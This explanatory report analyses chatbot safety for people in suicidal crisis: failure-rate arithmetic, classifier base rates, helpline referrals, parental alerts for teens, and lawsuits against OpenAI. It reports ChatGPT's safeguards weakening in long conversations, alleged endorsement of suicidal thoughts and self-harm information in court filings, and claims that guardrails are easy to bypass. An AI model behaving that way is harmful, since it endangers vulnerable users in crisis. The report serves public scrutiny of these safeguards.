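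The test and audit figures also have different denominators. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to 10% of dangerous requests, and one conversation in 1,000 contains such a request. It would fail 10% of the time on a test made up of dangerous requests, but in only 0.01% of all conversations. Both figures would be correct, but the 10% figure describes the risk to people who make such requests.

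### What a small rate means at ChatGPT's scale

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Bentley and colleagues put this at roughly 1.2 million people, which implies about 800 million weekly users. By September 2026, ChatGPT's claimed user base was more than a billion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026). If the share hadn't changed, at least 1.5 million people a week would be having such conversations.

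Nobody has published a reliable failure rate for these users, so the 1% below is purely an assumption:

1,200,000 people × 1% = 12,000 people a week

An assumed failure rate of 0.1% would mean 1,200 people affected a week, and 10% would mean 120,000. Multiplying these figures by 52 wouldn't give the number of people affected in a year, because many of the same people probably return from week to week.

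The 1.2 million figure is uncertain. OpenAI warns that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the estimate significantly. If its detection system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, a third of the 0.15% would be false alarms. The system must also miss some people, particularly those who never say anything explicit.

OpenAI estimates from real traffic that, after its October 2025 changes, responses on suicide and self-harm fell short of its policies 65% less often, but it doesn't give the starting rate. A starting rate of 3% would have fallen to about 1%, and a starting rate of 0.3% to about 0.1%. Applied to 1.2 million people, the difference between those remaining rates is more than 11,000 people a week.

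### What classifiers and helpline referrals catch

OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages, or one in 2,000, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, even a good classifier would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the classifier from the earlier invented example, which catches 95% of these messages and wrongly flags 1% of all others, screened every message. Less than 5% of its flags would be right.

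Ash's two-stage classifier reduces false alarms but misses some conversations that contain a risk. Among the conversations the judge flagged, it caught at most 456 of the 536 that contained a risk (85%). Without the conversational model as a second safeguard, at least 80 conversations would have had no crisis resources. The model supplied them in 77 of those (96%).

The model can also respond to signs of risk that the classifier misses. One user explained a private code of symbols and colours for different levels of risk, and later used only the code. The classifier didn't flag the coded messages, but Ash responded to them with crisis resources. It is unknown how often the banner made up for a poor reply from Ash, because the psychologists didn't read the conversations that the classifier had flagged.

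In its August 2025 post on people in crisis, OpenAI explains that classifiers check ChatGPT's answers and automatically block those that break the company's safety rules, with stronger protection for minors and people who aren't logged in. OpenAI also trains the model to refer users to a helpline, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in the UK. At that time, human reviewers handled threats to other people and could contact the police, but OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy.

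In that post, OpenAI acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious an answer was and let it through, and that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, then break its own rules after many more messages. Adding a classifier helps with this second problem only if it recognises the later answer as harmful.

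Two months later, OpenAI reported that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. OpenAI based the conversations on real situations and chose ones likely to cause failures, so the result suggests a substantial improvement. But OpenAI wrote the test and used its own definition of reliability, and, like its other hard tests, this one doesn't estimate how often real conversations go wrong.

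Anthropic had newer Claude models take over partway through real conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles, which users had shared through a feedback button. The earlier replies came from older Claude models, which had sometimes handled the conversation badly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 73% for Sonnet 4.5 and 36% for the earlier Opus 4.1. A model can therefore recover from a bad start, but conversations shared through a feedback button may not be typical.

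### Alerts to parents

A banner only helps if the person in crisis decides to use it, while ChatGPT's parental alerts notify a parent of the danger. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and in August 2026 it launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that added alerts about eating disorders. Parents can receive alerts only after they create an account and link it to their teenager's.

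ChatGPT also has to identify the user as a teenager. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that users get the teen version automatically if they give an age from 13 to 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18.

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, tested the new version and published its results in October 2026. Its testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. They received alerts only on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. Across all the tests of mental health conditions, ChatGPT failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals the institute thought were necessary.

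The lack of alerts on new accounts is unlikely to be due to chance. If alerts worked on half of such accounts, the chance of seeing no alerts on all 13 would be about one in 8,000. But if they worked on one account in five, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none, so the tests can't show that alerts never work on new accounts.

Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports the same assessment's overall count, and that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. The system didn't necessarily miss 448 emergencies, because several prompts may have come from one account and a parent doesn't need a separate alert for each worrying message. The result on new accounts is much stronger evidence of a problem.

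The institute infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. This would spare many parents false alarms about school essays, but it would miss a teenager who opens an account during a crisis. False alarms are harmful too, because they can reveal something private to a parent and make the teenager less willing to confide again.

ChatGPT's refusals held up better than the alerts. The News International's *ChatGPT faces new teen safety warning* (2026) reports that the institute found ChatGPT did not give instructions for suicide or self-harm.

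The institute receives money from philanthropy and industry, including companies whose products it evaluates, but says it has full editorial independence. Its testers also found that accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even after the user claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged this. A teenager who lies about their age at sign-up may therefore never get the extra protection.

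Each requirement reduces the number of parents who hear about a crisis. If half of teenagers at risk had a linked account, and the system sent an alert for 80% of those accounts, only 40% of the at-risk teenagers' parents would get one. The actual rates are unknown. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, the institute asked how many families had linked their accounts, how often the system failed to send an alert, and how long alerts took to arrive.

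### Lawsuits over deaths

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI (*Raine v. OpenAI*). According to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*, they allege that ChatGPT gave him harmful guidance and that he had told it he was at risk. Many other lawsuits followed.

In February 2026, a California court ordered twelve cases against OpenAI to be coordinated, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous, and that it reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and provided information about self-harm. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) includes *Raine* among the twelve. The motion for coordination discussed eight of the cases, five of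 which were brought over a death.

The number of coordinated cases later grew to 19, according to the Lanier Law Firm, whose managing attorney is one of the plaintiffs' lead lawyers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that plaintiffs filed four more suits in San Francisco in October 2026, and that their lawyers expect these to join the same proceeding. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents some of the plaintiffs, says one of these suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old.

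The court decided that the cases share questions of law and fact and that one court in San Francisco should handle them together. It did not decide whether ChatGPT's answers were defective or contributed to anyone's death.

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged a general weakness in its safeguards during long conversations. This makes it more plausible that they failed for a particular user, but doesn't establish that they did in any of these cases. A plaintiff would need that user's conversations to show the failure, and would still have to connect it to the death. More than a million people a week discuss suicidal plans or intent with ChatGPT, so some will die by suicide even if it answers all of them well.

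The number of lawsuits can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Some families never see a relative's conversations or don't want to sue, while others may sue over a death the chatbot did not cause. If the cases go to trial, the evidence could include complete conversations, which would show whether the model refused at first and what happened afterwards.

State governments have also sued. Florida filed a case in June 2026, and a federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On October 14, the attorneys general of eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits. According to Bernard and Hendrix, these suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. The alleged harms include assisting with suicide or failing to discourage it, and some of the states argue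 that ChatGPT's guardrails are easy to get around.

The states' cases may be easier to prove than the families'. A family claiming that ChatGPT caused a death has to establish what led to it, which is very difficult with suicide. A state that accuses OpenAI of misleading parents can focus on what the company promised and how well its safeguards worked, so it might win without a court deciding whether ChatGPT contributed to a particular death.
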